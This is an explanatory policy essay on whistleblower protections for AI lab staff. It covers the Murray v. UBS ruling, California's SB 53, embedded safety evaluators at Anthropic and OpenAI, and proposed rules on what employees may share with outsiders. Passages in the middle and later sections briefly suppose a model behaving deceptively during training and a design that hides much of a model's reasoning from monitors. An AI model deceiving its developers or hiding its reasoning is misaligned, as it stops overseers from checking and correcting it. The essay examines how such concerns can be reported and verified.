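In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court made the employer's state of mind less important. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, a bank, and financial regulations required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew the reports. UBS dismissed him in 2012, during job cuts. A jury found in his favour, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate.

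The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee has to show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal, but need not prove that the employer acted out of hostility. The burden would shift to UBS even if a manager bore Murray no ill will and chose him for redundancy because he had become difficult for the trading desk to work with.

The ruling interpreted a federal law, but SB 53 also uses the phrase "contributing factor", so California's courts may well read it the same way. OpenAI could then sincerely say that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns and still lose. Suppose an executive thought Balesni's proposal showed that he would put the wider safety community ahead of the company, and therefore trusted him less. The executive might describe this as a problem of trust, but a court could consider it a contributing factor if the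 proposal was a protected report.

After Murray's victory, the appeals court threw out the verdict a second time, in February 2025, because it thought the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely for the jury. This was thirteen years after UBS dismissed him. A similar case started by an AI reviewer today could still be in court a decade after people stopped using the model in dispute.

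### Embedded evaluators as an outlet for staff

Companies could avoid some of these disputes by giving staff an outsider they may lawfully speak to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to do this with embedded evaluators, though both keep some restrictions.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. It told employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories. One is model architecture (how a model is built), which Anthropic said had a high risk of leaking. Anthropic employees therefore have a much clearer rule than Korbak seems to have had. But the exception covers the subject that worried the three researchers, since a model's architecture can determine how much of its reasoning anyone can read.

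The same month, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Redacting details of how to break a safeguard is reasonable, but redacting the fact that the safeguard broke is much less so. Readers usually can't tell which kind of information was removed, though the evaluator can at least say how much the omissions matter.

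OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deal with that problem better. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI gives assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

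The terms are less helpful to an employee with a private concern. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff, must record formal conversations and works on OpenAI's computers. If OpenAI later accused an employee of leaking, she could use the record to show what she had said. But a hostile manager could also use it to find out who had been talking to Apollo. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders at all.

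In early December, OpenAI and its evaluator Apollo argued publicly about how much access Apollo was getting. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, thought the access was too limited and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

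This dispute matters to objectors because Apollo can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has its own evidence. Suppose an employee says that a model behaved deceptively at a stage of training that Apollo can't examine. Apollo couldn't check this independently, so OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to attest to it. Wider access makes it harder for a company to do that.

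SB 53 also does not list embedded evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, so telling one about a danger would not by itself be protected. The Institute for Law and AI points out that SB 53 does not protect the evaluators against retaliation either. A company can fill both gaps by contract. It could promise to treat a good-faith report to an embedded evaluator exactly as it would a report to the board, and allow employees and evaluators to enforce that promise in court.

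Until a company does so, a government office may be the safer choice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, and his office invited "anyone with information relevant to this case" to get in touch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and refused to give investigators details of other incidents. OpenAI says it has been open about those incidents and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

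California's general whistleblower law forbids OpenAI to punish an employee for giving California's attorney general what she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking. She has no such clear protection if she gives the same evidence to METR, even though METR would probably understand it better.

### Rules that would make these disputes decidable

A company can't stop people from disagreeing about its motives, but it can make sure that someone is able to check its account. The cheapest improvement would be a list of what staff may share and with whom. It could look like this:

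| Information | Embedded evaluator | Other outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's own opinions and published work | Yes | Yes |
| Safety test results and records of incidents | Yes | With written permission |
| How a model's design affects whether people can monitor it | Yes, in person | With written permission |
| Full technical designs | Only if the safety officer agrees | No |
| Model weights and working attacks | No, except on company systems | No |

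The third row matters most for disputes like the October one. A researcher should be able to tell an evaluator that a new design hides half of a model's reasoning without explaining how to build the design. Some cases would still be unclear, so the company should name a person who must answer questions about the list within a day. The company should not discipline an employee for following that person's written advice.

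The rules also need to cover how people communicate. If staff have to talk to evaluators regularly, the company can give them an encrypted app that keeps messages for, say, a year, and require them to use it. An employee who then moves the conversation to disappearing messages on a personal phone has broken a rule she knew about. The company should also state in advance when it may ask to inspect a personal phone, and limit any search to messages relevant to the inquiry.

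Anyone dismissed for breaching confidentiality should get the reasons in writing, including the rule, the date, the type of information and the person who received it. To take an invented example, the letter could read, "On 4 August you sent a description of an unreleased training method to a researcher at another organisation, without permission." This reveals no secret and gives the employee a specific allegation to answer. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a good reason not to publish such a letter but doesn't justify withholding it from the employee. Minnesota already requires employers to state the true reason in writing if a dismissed employee asks for it in time.

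Company lawyers may dislike this because written reasons can become evidence in court. But under California's test the company needs good evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, and a letter written at the time is more convincing than an explanation prepared for a trial two years later.

Finally, if the employee had raised a safety concern in the previous year or so, an outsider should investigate before the dismissal takes effect. The board's safety committee could propose three investigators who have no other business with the company, and the employee could choose one. Meanwhile, the company could suspend her access to its systems but keep paying her. The investigator would see the secret material and establish whether she broke a written rule and how the company had treated everyone else known to have broken it.

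The second question, whether the company treated others who did the same thing equally, is often more revealing. If 40 people had used an unapproved app to talk to outsiders and the company dismissed only three critics, the investigator would have good grounds to suspect retaliation. She would not have those grounds if the three were the only ones who had sent out details of an unreleased model. She should give her full findings to the employee and the committee within 30 days, and a short version to the staff, who would otherwise have to rely on rumours to decide whether it is safe to object to the next launch.
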